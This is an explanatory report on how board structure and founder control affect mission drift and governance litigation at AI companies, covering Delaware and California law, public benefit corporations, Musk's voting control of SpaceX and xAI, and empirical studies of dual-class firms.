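# How board structure and founder control affect mission drift and litigation in AI companies

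## Who controls a company, and what counts as mission drift or governance litigation

Corporate governance is the system of rules for directing a company and holding the people who direct it accountable. In most large companies, investors have ultimate control because they elect the board. Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems work differently. A charity chooses OpenAI's board, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of Anthropic's, and Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Supporters of such arrangements hope they will keep a company to its stated purpose when that purpose conflicts with making money. Critics expect them to do the opposite and to lead to lawsuits. Assessing these views requires some knowledge of company law and care over what "mission drift" means, since scholars disagree about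 the term.

### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders own a company's stock but are mostly not in charge of the company. Directors sit on its board, and executives (officers, in legal language) run it from day to day. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the business or directs the people who do. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, and every other state has an equivalent rule, as Open Casebook notes. So the board normally hires and fires the chief executive and decides strategy. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on certain big transactions, which also need the board's approval, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*.

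Even a shareholder with most of the votes has to go through the board. The Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) describes a case in which a majority owner tried to appoint officers directly, and the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, refused to allow it. The owner has to elect directors who will then make the appointment.

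Shareholders elect directors for one-year terms, as the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Roven v. Cotter* explains, unless the company has a classified board. A classified board usually has three groups of directors, with one elected each year, so challengers need two annual meetings to win a majority. Holders of most of the votes can also remove a director between elections, with or without a reason, though on a classified board they normally need a cause such as misconduct. Directors cannot remove a fellow director. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* recounts how the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw in 2010 that would have avoided this rule by shrinking the board.

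As an exception, a company's charter may let the holders of one class of stock elect particular directors, and then only those holders can remove them without cause. This matters for AI companies because such a class can give control of the board to someone other than the main investors, which is how Anthropic's trust works.

Founder control is the power of one or a few founders to decide shareholder votes or board membership, whatever share of the company they own. Founders usually get this power through dual-class stock, in which some shares carry more votes than others. A founder who holds most of the votes and is also chief executive chooses the directors who are supposed to supervise them. Delaware's statute also treats someone with only a third of the votes as a controller, if that person has managerial authority and, in practice, as much power as a majority holder. *Superstar CEOs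 and Corporate Law* (2023) describes chief executives who need no votes to dominate their boards, because people believe the company cannot do without them.

### Whom directors serve

Directors and controlling shareholders owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to inform themselves before they decide (care) and not to put their own interests ahead of the company's (loyalty). Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors who acted carefully and loyally, even if the decision turned out badly. Loyalty also includes a duty to oversee the company. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) traces this duty through the Delaware cases from *Caremark* to *McDonald's* and argues that exposure to personal liability begins before a company starts using an AI tool.

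For whose benefit directors must be careful and loyal depends on the legal form of the organisation.

| | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Nonprofit charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom do directors serve? | Shareholders | Shareholders, people the company affects, and a stated public benefit, in balance | The charitable purpose |
| Who can enforce that? | Any shareholder, subject to court rules | Shareholders above a minimum holding | The attorney general, insiders and a few others |
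| Who gets the profits? | Shareholders | Shareholders | No private owner |

According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may look after employees or the public only so far as this also serves the shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh the interests of all three groups. However, under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In an unlisted PBC worth $500 billion, 2% would be $10 billion, so only founders and very large investors could sue. If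 the company listed, shareholders with $2 million of stock could sue. A PBC must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, but no court there ruled on its directors' duties until 29 July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a lender to international students that was running short of cash. Two funds that already held about a quarter of its stock offered a rescue loan. They also wanted the right to convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the 2021 funding round. Conversion would raise their stake to about 85%. A committee of three independent directors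 agreed. Other shareholders sued, mainly because they thought the committee had not searched hard enough for a better offer.

In an ordinary corporation, that complaint would have fallen under the *Revlon* rule, which requires directors who sell control to seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the rule cannot bind directors who have to balance three interests, and dismissed the suit under the PBC statute's safe harbour. The safe harbour protects a decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and a sensible person could approve the result. The shareholders had challenged only the search for a better price, and had not alleged that the committee failed to inform itself about the public benefit or the other people affected. The duty to balance interests therefore ended up protecting the directors. The law firm Cooley points out that MPower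 won because of this gap in the complaint, not because its records proved that anyone had balanced the interests.

Leaving the PBC form is fairly easy too. In 2020 Delaware stopped requiring a supermajority vote to convert into or out of it. A founder who holds most of the votes and has a willing board could therefore abandon PBC status, unless the company's charter sets stricter requirements.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It can make a profit and offer reasonable pay for work, but it cannot pay profit out to owners. According to the IRS's *Inurement/private benefit* page, federal tax rules bar any part of a charity's net earnings from going to a private shareholder or individual. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, limits who can sue to hold directors to the charitable purpose. Section 5142 of the Corporations Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*,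 allows suits for breach of a charitable trust only by the organisation and its members, its officers and directors, people with a property or contractual interest in the assets, and the attorney general or someone the attorney general authorises. Members of the general public cannot sue on their own, and neither can donors who kept no interest in their gifts.

A director with standing to sue can lose their board seat while the case is pending. In *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), Debra Turner, a director of a California charitable foundation, sued four fellow directors in May 2017 over their handling of a $15 million settlement. The board elected its own members. That November the four nominated one another for re-election, nobody nominated Turner, and two lower courts then threw out her claims because she was no longer a director. The California Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that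 directors accused of wrongdoing could otherwise end a case by removing whoever brought it, and that the attorney general cannot do all the enforcing alone.

### What mission drift is

Much of the research on mission drift comes from microfinance, which provides small loans to poor people. Some lenders began making larger loans, which moved them towards better-off customers than those they had set out to serve. Grimes, Williams and Zhao's *Anchors Aweigh* extends the idea to every kind of organisation. It defines drift as a perceived gap between what an organisation does and its image, meaning what outsiders see as central and distinctive about it.

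They then sort the behaviour behind it by whether leaders coordinated the change and whether it affected the core of the business or only its edges. Google set out to organise the world's information and later went into robotics and biotechnology. Its leaders were plainly doing this on purpose, so audiences saw it as growth. General Motors let its brands' price ranges overlap, and customers saw cars that no longer fitted their brands. Drift in this sense can even be good for an organisation if the world has changed since its mission was set.

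Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) object in *Anchors Aweigh?* that this blurs drift into ordinary strategic change, whereas earlier researchers had meant something slow and unintended that people often notice only afterwards. They also doubt that most organisations have a single mission to drift from. A nanotechnology start-up that puts more money into basic science could be drifting away from selling products, or it could be investing in the products it will sell later. The same problem arises with any PBC, whose directors have several aims by law, and with an AI company that sells products to pay for safety research.

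Their first objection seems right. A company with a good press office could also drift a long way without anyone noticing, so it is safer to define mission drift by conduct than by perception. Mission drift is then a lasting move in what an organisation does away from its stated purpose, whether or not the wording changes. It differs from an openly decided change of purpose, in which the people with authority announce a new purpose, approve it by the proper procedure, and only then act on it, so anyone with a right to object knows what to object to. New wording that arrives after the conduct does not undo the drift. Facebook, for example, as Grimes and colleagues tell it, adopted a new mission statement after critics had complained that its handling of personal data betrayed the old one. An open change may still be a bad one, or an unlawful one if the assets belong to a charity.

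### Which lawsuits are about governance

A lawsuit is about governance when it concerns how people used their power over an organisation, or what they told investors about that power. Claims for breach of fiduciary duty are the clearest example. They often take the form of a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, so any money recovered normally goes to the company. A charitable trust claim alleges that someone diverted assets from their charitable purpose. In a securities class action, investors jointly allege that a company misled them when they traded its securities. This counts as governance litigation if the statement at issue was about who controlled the company or what limits they were under.

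Suits over harmful products, copyright or unfair competition are not governance litigation, however large the sums, but one event can lead to both kinds of suit. Customers injured by a faulty product may bring a claim about the product. If shareholders then sue the directors for ignoring warnings, that oversight claim is about governance. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis, 2026) treats Musk's case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a governance fight. The two founders disagreed about how to build a powerful technology, and they argued their positions in terms of charitable purpose, fiduciary duty and corporate control.

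### Two opposed hypotheses

The missing-checks hypothesis is that concentrated control leaves nobody able to stop the person who has it, so mission drift and lawsuits should both increase. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) warns that a founder who runs the company may pursue a costly and fanciful vision at everyone else's risk. *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) argues that a founder's talent may justify special voting rights when a company first lists, but that this advantage tends to fade over the years. It proposes that the rights expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless unaffiliated shareholders vote to extend them.

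According to the shielding hypothesis, the threat to a company's mission comes from its investors. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, a conceptual paper, draws on earlier studies to argue that heavy dependence on one source of money can itself cause drift. AI companies need a great deal of money. Microsoft, for example, put $10 billion into OpenAI within months of ChatGPT's debut, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Under the shielding hypothesis, investors who cannot take control of a company cannot distort its mission. Goshen and Hamdani, in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, make a related case for founders, who value control because it lets them pursue a vision that others doubt.

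*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* uses "vision" to mean any business strategy that the founder sincerely expects to beat the market, whether or not it relates to a public mission. A founder's voting control protects whatever strategy the founder prefers, even if the founder loses interest in the mission.

A charity or trust in control might avoid this, since its members have no personal fortune at stake. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* gives this some support, arguing that a sincere purpose can motivate managers and staff and partly replace shareholder oversight. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School are much less hopeful. In an abstract on LexBlog, they argue that the one earlier experiment with self-appointed guardians of a mission, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, hurt investors and achieved the opposite of the mission.

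Both hypotheses could be true of different companies, or of one company at different times. Grimes and colleagues propose that organisations are most likely to change their core business when they have either very little freedom over their resources or a great deal. With little freedom, they follow whoever pays. With a great deal, they get careless, and the paper's example is America Online's $165 billion purchase of Time Warner when its own share price was at a record high. The proposition is theoretical and not based on a data set. Still, it suggests that an AI company could face both risks if it needs billions in outside funding and has a leader whom nobody can overrule on how to spend it.

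Shielding a board from investors should reduce mission drift, but it may well lead to more lawsuits from investors whom the board overrules for the sake of the mission.

### Why counting lawsuits can mislead

The number of lawsuits depends on how much misconduct there is and how likely it is that someone finds out, has the right to sue and thinks it worth the cost. Suppose one company commits ten breaches of duty and is sued over five of them, while another commits twenty and is sued over one. Judged by lawsuits alone, the second company looks better, even though it committed twice as many breaches.

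Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen public benefit corporations trading on public markets or planning to, but case law on their directors' duties remains scarce. That may be because directors have behaved well, but cases would be rare either way, since shareholders need a minimum stake to sue, directors have a strong safe harbour, and the intended beneficiaries have no right to sue. A lack of lawsuits against charities is similarly hard to interpret, because so few people have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim.

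Founder control also changes the legal test. Delaware judges have sometimes deferred to founder-chief executives and sometimes widened the definition of control to apply "entire fairness" review, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. Under that stricter test, defendants generally have to show that both the price and the process were fair. Suits against controllers may therefore get further and encourage similar suits, even if controllers behave no worse than anyone else. In 2025, Delaware narrowed the definition of a controller and gave most controllers' deals a safe harbour if a committee of disinterested directors, or a vote of disinterested shareholders, properly approves them. If suits against founders then become less common, the new rules could explain the drop even if founders' behaviour hasn't changed.

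## How founders keep voting control at xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by May 2024. It later merged with his social network X and now belongs to SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company. SpaceX went public in June 2026, and Musk controls it through a class of stock with ten votes per share.

### How multi-class stock separates votes from ownership

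Multi-class stock gives some shares more votes than others, but every share is an equal stake in the company. The founder keeps the shares with extra votes, and the public buys the ordinary ones. The company can then raise a lot of money by selling new one-vote shares without greatly reducing the founder's share of the votes.

Suppose a company has 110 shares. The founder owns ten of them, with ten votes each, and everyone else owns the other 100, with one vote each. Both sides have 100 votes, so the founder has half the votes with 1/11 of the equity, or about 9.1%. More generally, if a founder owns a fraction *e* of the company, all in shares with *k* votes, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's fraction of the votes is

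*ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*)

If a founder's shares carry *k* votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder holds half the votes with 1/(*k* + 1) of the equity. With twenty votes per share, that is 1/21 of the equity, or about 4.8%. With ten votes per share, a founder who owns 20% of the company has 71% of the votes.

The wedge is the gap between someone's share of the votes and their share of the ownership. It matters because the founder makes the decisions while other shareholders bear most of the losses. If a company loses $1 billion, a founder who owns 9.1% of it loses $91 million. A deal that costs the company $1 billion, such as buying another business from the founder at an inflated price, therefore still benefits the founder if they personally make more than $91 million from it.

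### How many of SpaceX's votes Musk has

Published figures for Musk's share of the votes at SpaceX range from about 79% to 85%. According to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), SpaceX's final prospectus, filed on 12 June 2026, gives 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their option to sell extra shares. The banks seem to have used the full option, because Reuters reported that the sale raised $85.7 billion, the amount SpaceX would receive if every extra share were sold. So 82.3% is the best figure for the end of the offering.

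| Musk's votes | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
| About 79% | Press reports from April 2026, before SpaceX published a prospectus |
| 85.1% | Before the offering, counting shares Musk could buy with options |
| 84.4% | After the offering, counting the same options |
| 82.4% | After the offering, counting only shares that exist |
| 82.3% | The same, with the banks' extra shares |

Readers can check most of these figures against the share counts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX expected to have 7.38 billion one-vote Class A shares and 5.70 billion ten-vote Class B shares after the offering, for a total of 64.3 billion votes. Musk had 0.85 billion Class A shares and 5.22 billion Class B shares, which gave him 53.0 billion votes, or 82.4% of the total. The two higher figures come from a table that, under a securities rule, treats shares a person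 could buy within 60 days as already owned. Musk had options on 350 million Class B shares. The table also uses a share count from a month later.

The 79% figure usually appears with the claim that Musk owns 42% of the equity. On 21 April, The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) attributed both numbers to a public prospectus, but SpaceX did not publish one until 20 May. The cover of its confidential draft left Musk's percentage blank. The numbers are probably old. Wccftech's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Stake Drops Slightly* reports that a filing with the Federal Communications Commission showed Musk with 42.3% of the stock and 78.2% of the votes in July 2022.

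Based on the share counts in the prospectus, Musk owned about 46% of SpaceX after the offering, about 36 percentage points less than his share of the votes. Reuters reported a stake of 48.4% at the end of June, but that figure includes the options.

### Votes from shares Musk has not earned

Musk owns less than 46% outright, because that figure includes 1.3 billion shares from pay awards that may never become fully his. In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted him one billion Class B shares on two conditions. SpaceX must reach a series of market values, from $500 billion for the first fifteenth of the award to $7.5 trillion for the last, and it must establish a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. A second award, of 302 million Class B shares, depends on similar market values and on data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. It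 replaced an xAI award that SpaceX had converted into a right to one-vote shares, so the exchange multiplied the votes by ten. Musk must still be working for SpaceX when the conditions are met, but there is no deadline, according to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026).

Musk can vote all of these shares now. They carry about 13 billion votes, a fifth of the total. Without them, he would have about 78% of the votes and 40% of the equity, so he would still control SpaceX today. These shares would matter a lot to his control if he sold others.

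The Mars condition could be seen as holding Musk to SpaceX's mission, since the billion shares are worth nothing to him if there is no colony. However, it applies only to the shares' financial value, because the board chose not to withhold the votes until SpaceX met the targets.

### Who chooses the board and who can remove Musk

SpaceX planned to have eight directors when it listed. Class B shareholders, voting separately, elect 51% of the board, rounded up, or five directors. All shareholders vote together on the other three. Musk has about 92% of the Class B stock and most of the combined vote, so he can choose all eight. If other investors ever gained a majority of the combined vote, they could still fill only three seats, because Class B shareholders keep the right to elect the other five as long as any Class B share exists.

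Musk also has unusual protection as chief executive. Even in most companies with dual-class shares, the board can dismiss the chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. The founder could then replace the directors, but would have to overrule them in public. Under SpaceX's charter, only a majority vote of the Class B stock can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so the other seven directors could not dismiss him even if they all decided he was no longer fit to run the company. Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which officials who oversee large investment funds wrote that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can lose the job only by voting against himself.

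SpaceX is also a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one holder or group has over half the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from its requirements for a majority of independent directors and fully independent pay and nominating committees. SpaceX classes five of its eight directors as independent, but it is not obliged to keep an independent majority. It uses the exemption for its pay and nominating committee. One of the committee's three members is Antonio Gracias, whose investment firm leases computing equipment to xAI under contracts worth about $20 billion. The chair, Ira Ehrenpreis, counts as independent under Nasdaq's rules but also sits on the board of Tesla, the carmaker that Musk runs.

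SpaceX's Class B shares keep their extra votes until the holder converts them or transfers them to someone outside a permitted group. That group includes family members and certain trusts, so the control could outlast Musk. The shares have no sunset clause, which some companies adopt to end special voting rights after a set time or event. When other Class B holders sell, their shares turn into ordinary ones and Musk holds a larger proportion of the class.

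### What happened to xAI's public purpose

xAI began with a legal commitment that SpaceX does not have. Peterson, in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, reported that Musk had set it up as a benefit corporation in Nevada, that state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment", and Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report, according to The Decoder. The purpose was so broad that it would have been hard to prove that xAI had betrayed it. Nobody outside xAI had to approve its creation, although Tesla shareholders later sued Musk for starting an AI company outside Tesla.

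xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) by 9 May 2024, according to Nevada records reported by CNBC and cited by TipRanks. Earlier that year, Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission. xAI did not publicise its change of status, which became known only when a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, found the filings. A summary of CNBC's report on Dailymotion adds that xAI never published an impact report, and that Musk's lawyer was still describing the company as a PBC in court papers in May 2025. Because xAI was a PBC for less than a year and a half, it is unlikely to have owed more than one impact report, which makes the lack of reports weaker evidence.

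xAI's shareholders were the people best placed to object, if they knew about the change, but Musk controlled the company. The public, whom the status was supposed to benefit, had no vote. Dropping the status was not in itself mission drift, because a company can change its legal form and carry on doing the same things. But it was not an open change of purpose either, since xAI did not announce it.

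In March 2025 xAI bought X. Musk was a shareholder, director and officer of both companies, so he was on both sides of the deal. Investors in either company could have complained that the price was unfair, though critics quoted in the CNBC report argue that Nevada law shields companies from their shareholders. The combined company did not become a PBC again.

SpaceX then bought xAI on 2 February 2026, paying entirely in stock. The deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web, so SpaceX's existing shareholders ended up with 80% of the combined company. Whether that was fair to them depends on what xAI was really worth. If it was worth $150 billion, the combined company would be worth $1.15 trillion and their 80% would be worth $920 billion, so they would have given $80 billion to xAI's shareholders. Musk owned shares in both companies, so an inflated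 price for xAI would have made him money overall if he owned a larger percentage of xAI than of SpaceX.

SpaceX's private investors had the most reason to object to the merger. People who bought shares in June had no say in it, but they could have read about it in the prospectus and decided not to buy. They could also have seen that the combined business lost $4.9 billion in 2025 (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026). Buyers who object to a later deal will find it harder to sue, because SpaceX's bylaws set a high minimum shareholding for some suits and push others towards arbitration.

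At each of these steps, only investors had a right to object, and they would have complained about price or control. None of them had a particular reason to defend the public benefit, and some may have welcomed its removal.

### The case for Musk's control and the case against it

Founders usually defend dual-class shares as a way to pursue a long-term vision, as Fortune notes. SpaceX fits that defence better than most companies, because orbital data centres and a city on Mars would take many years and a great deal of money before they earned anything, and investors might well stop them if they could. Goshen and Hamdani's central argument for letting founders keep control is that a founder may understand a technology in ways that outsiders cannot check. SpaceX tells investors that it is "highly dependent" on Musk. Its prospectus also warned buyers that they would have little or no influence,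 yet the shares rose 19% on their first day, according to National Law Review.

In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that even if Musk is the best person to make SpaceX as valuable as possible, investors should still worry about how he will divide that value. SpaceX buys from and works with Musk's other companies, and Bebchuk and Kastiel say its charter leaves him free to take any business opportunity presented to SpaceX. This is slightly too strong, because the charter makes an exception for opportunities that come to a director or officer "expressly and solely" in their SpaceX role. But Musk runs several companies, so it would often be easy to say that an offer came to him in more than one role. SpaceX's audit committee will review deals with insiders, though its members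 come from a board that Musk can choose.

They also point out that someone who is the right leader at 54 may not be at 74 or 84. If Musk dies or becomes incapacitated, control would presumably pass to heirs or trustees, whom the prospectus does not name. This seems to be the most serious problem with defending the structure on the grounds of Musk's rare knowledge, since his heirs wouldn't inherit that knowledge along with his votes.

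They also object that Musk could sell most of his stake and stay in charge. The share counts support this. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares, so Musk needs only slightly more than that, about 3.6% of SpaceX, to keep a majority of the class and, with it, five of the eight board seats. Once a lock-up agreement ends in June 2027, he could sell every share he has already earned and still have 73% of the remaining Class B stock through his unearned awards. He would have to stay employed to keep those awards, but only the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive.

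Finally, Bebchuk and Kastiel note that Musk cannot be fired but has made no promise about how much time he will give SpaceX. They point to how long he spent away from Tesla while buying Twitter and working for the US government. SpaceX acknowledges that Musk does not work for it full time.

Three days before SpaceX's prospectus became final, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, asked the company for one vote per share in its letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Failing that, it wanted a sunset clause ending unequal voting rights after seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to extend them. It also asked that at least two-thirds of the directors be independent, and that the board have either an independent chair or a lead independent director with real powers. The letter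 says that Musk's share of the votes would rise to 88.4% after the offering, which looks like a misprint for 84.4%, since selling one-vote shares to the public could only reduce his share. SpaceX went ahead with two classes of stock and no sunset clause.

A seven-year sunset on Musk's voting control seems a reasonable compromise for investors. It would give him until 2033 to prove doubters wrong, after which he would have to persuade them. But it would do little to protect xAI's original purpose. Under the missing-checks hypothesis, shareholders who could overrule Musk might stop him from using xAI for private ends. They would have no duty, though, to ask whether its products were good for society, and with the company losing billions of dollars a year, they would have strong reasons to put revenue first.

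## What studies of founder-controlled companies find

SpaceX is one company with a very unusual founder, so it cannot show whether founder control usually helps or harms. Researchers have compared thousands of other companies, but nearly all their studies measure company value, share performance or how well companies spend their cash. The results are direct evidence about whether founders use control at investors' expense, but only indirect evidence about mission drift, since a company can become more valuable by abandoning its purpose.

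### Startups before they list

Founders usually control the board at first and lose that control as they raise money. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) traced the boards of 7,780 venture-backed startups between 2002 and 2017. At the first funding round, founders and other executives held most of the seats at 47% of companies. At the second, 36% had shared control, meaning neither side had a majority and independent directors could break ties. By the fourth, investors controlled 62% of boards.

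Founders have been giving up less control to investors. Ewens and Malenko found that investors controlled the board after the second round at 60% of the startups that first raised money in 2003, but at only about 25% of those that did so in 2013. Cheaper computing seems to be part of the reason. When Amazon introduced its cloud computing service in 2006, some kinds of startup needed much less money at the outset, and investor control became less likely among them relative to startups the change hardly affected. AI developers need enormous sums early on, which should favour investors. However, the study also found that founders keep more control where venture capital is plentiful, and it has been very plentiful for the best-known AI companies.

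Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, argues that founders who refuse to share control make their startups less valuable, because good investors, co-founders and managers want a say. The study used surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science startups from 2005 to 2012. It scored each startup from 0 to 2, giving one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if insiders held most of the board seats. Each extra point was associated with a valuation about 15% lower among startups that answered more than once, and about 18% lower across all responses. (The paper gives 17.1% and 22.0%, but its coefficients show that these are the increases in value associated with a founder giving up a point.) The link was strongest in startups at least three years old, and did not differ reliably between businesses that need a lot of capital and those that need little.

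Comparing a startup with itself in different years rules out anything about it that never changes, such as where its founder used to work, but not events that affect both control and value. A startup that signs its first big customers may become more valuable, raise money and hire an experienced chief executive within a few months, even if the new chief executive did nothing to raise its value. Wasserman does not assume that causation runs in one direction. Only 10% to 20% of companies answered each survey. The valuations are prices that investors agreed to pay, which may be higher when the shares come with control.

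### Votes, ownership and company value

Studies of listed companies mostly compare those with dual-class shares and those without, which is only a rough test of founder control. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, review this research and add new data on 3,290 American listings. They cite a study by Field and Lowry in which only about a third of the companies that listed with dual-class shares between 1988 and 2017 had a founder as chief executive or chair. A corporate parent held the extra votes in about 22% of them.

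The older studies covered many family and media companies. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled the first comprehensive list of American dual-class companies, for 1995 to 2002. Insiders at these companies held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity on average. Company value, measured by Tobin's q (roughly market value divided by the value of assets), rose with the insiders' share of the equity and fell with their share of the votes.

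The evidence that ownership increases a company's value is stronger than the evidence that extra votes reduce it. To separate cause from correlation, Gompers and colleagues looked for characteristics that make dual-class shares more likely but should not otherwise affect value, such as having a person's name in the company's name. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this works, because such a name often means that the founder or family is still with the company, which may affect value directly. Even if the method is sound, the harm from extra votes almost entirely lost statistical significance when it was used, while the benefit from ownership mostly remained significant. Some founders' small ownership stakes, which limit how much they lose from their mistakes, may therefore be a bigger problem than their extra votes.

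Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) examined how insiders at dual-class companies might waste outside shareholders' money. Their largest sample covered 503 companies between 1995 and 2003. For each company, they compared insiders' voting power with their ownership by dividing their share of the votes by their share of the equity. At companies with a higher ratio, an extra dollar of corporate cash was worth less to outside shareholders, large capital projects added less to shareholder value, and chief executives earned more. Share prices at these companies also reacted worse to acquisitions, and managers were less likely to drop a deal after a poor market reaction.

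The missing-checks hypothesis predicts that controllers will behave this way. But the evidence is correlational, and the ratio combines votes and ownership into one number. Insiders with 80% of the votes and 40% of the equity have the same ratio as insiders with 40% and 20%, although only the first group can outvote everyone else.

The valuation of dual-class companies seems to depend a good deal on their age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, found that companies that listed with dual-class shares between 1980 and 2019 were at first valued more highly than single-class companies but later lost that premium. According to Adams and Ferreira, the published version matches 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies of similar size, industry and profitability. At the end of the year of listing, average Tobin's q was 3.20 for the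 dual-class companies and 2.81 for the matched companies, a premium of about 14%. In regressions with further controls, the premium lasted through the sixth year and became a discount of about 0.2 in q from the seventh. Only dual-class companies with founder-managers younger than 49 had a premium at listing.

Over the first eight years, the average wedge grew from 15 to 23 percentage points as insiders' stakes shrank, and the later discount appeared mainly where the wedge had widened. One possible explanation is that a founder's vision matters most at the start and poor incentives matter more later. Insiders may instead sell when they see that the best years are over, in which case decline would cause the wedge to widen, rather than the reverse.

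Kim and Michaely's 2019 study of 920 dual-class companies, which Adams and Ferreira also review, found a similar pattern. When mature companies announced a move to one vote per share, their stock gained 4.4% more than expected, while young companies that did so saw no gain. Investors apparently thought equal votes would improve the older companies but not the younger ones, though companies choose when to make such announcements.

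### Returns after listing

Bobby Reddy, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020), concluded from a review of American studies that dual-class companies had lower valuations on average, but better operating results and returns at least as high. Buyers who expect a founder to waste a fifth of a company's value can pay $80 for a share that would otherwise be worth $100 and still earn a normal return, so a low valuation does not make a share a bad investment. The founder gives up money for control by selling shares for less. Returns therefore measure whether a company did better or worse than buyers expected, not whether founder control was good for it.

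*Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) covers the longest period. Dual-class companies made up 10% of new American listings in 2014 and 41% (37 of 90) in 2025. Among technology companies, the 2025 figure was 48%. The table below shows average three-year returns from the first day's closing price for 9,253 companies that listed between 1980 and 2024. The last two columns compare each company with an established one of similar market value and price relative to assets.

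| Companies | Return, dual-class | Return, single-class | Gap to similar company, dual-class | Gap to similar company, single-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.5% | 18.0% | −1.9 points | −9.7 points |
| Technology | 42.7% | 19.7% | +18.6 points | −2.4 points |
| Other | 22.9% | 17.0% | −12.1 points | −13.8 points |

Nearly all of the dual-class advantage over similar companies comes from technology, which had 309 dual-class listings in 45 years. Outside technology, dual-class and single-class companies did about equally badly.

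MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026), by contrast, finds that multi-class companies performed worse than single-class ones. It compares 30 companies whose controlling holders had a larger share of the votes than of the equity with 30 that had a single class of shares. All of them raised at least $1 billion when they listed between 2011 and 2021. From listing to the end of 2025, the typical multi-class company trailed the American market by 22.4 percentage points a year, compared with 16 points for the typical single-class company. Of the multi-class companies with full price data, 79% fell more than 70% from their peak at some point, compared with 50% of the single-class companies.

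Ritter's and MSCI's results differ partly because Ritter reports averages, which a few huge successes can pull up, while MSCI reports medians. If nine companies lose 20% each and a tenth gains 500%, the average return is 32% and the median is a 20% loss. Someone who bought one of the ten at random would probably have lost money. The samples also differ. MSCI's is tiny, and most of its multi-class companies listed in 2020 or 2021. The gap was still 14.1 points among earlier listings, but that group included only about a dozen multi-class companies.

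### How selection can hide an effect or create one

Founders are better able to insist on extra votes when many investors want to fund their company. A comparison of companies with and without founder control therefore partly reflects how popular the companies were with investors.

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, half are in high demand and would be worth $10 billion each without founder control. The other half would be worth $4 billion each without it. Founders control 100 of the 200, and the table shows what a researcher would see depending on which 100 they control.

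| In-demand companies among the 100 with founder control | True effect of control on value | Average value with founder control | Average value without | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −10% | $7.92 billion | $5.20 billion | +52% |
| 56 | −10% | $6.62 billion | $6.64 billion | About zero |
| 20 | None | $5.20 billion | $8.80 billion | −41% |

In the top row, founder control harms every company but appears to help a great deal. In the middle row, it does the same harm but appears to have no effect. In the bottom row, it does no harm but appears very damaging. Something similar could affect the startups Wasserman studied, because a founder who cannot attract investors stays in charge by default. Selection may well push the results for private startups and newly listed companies in opposite directions.

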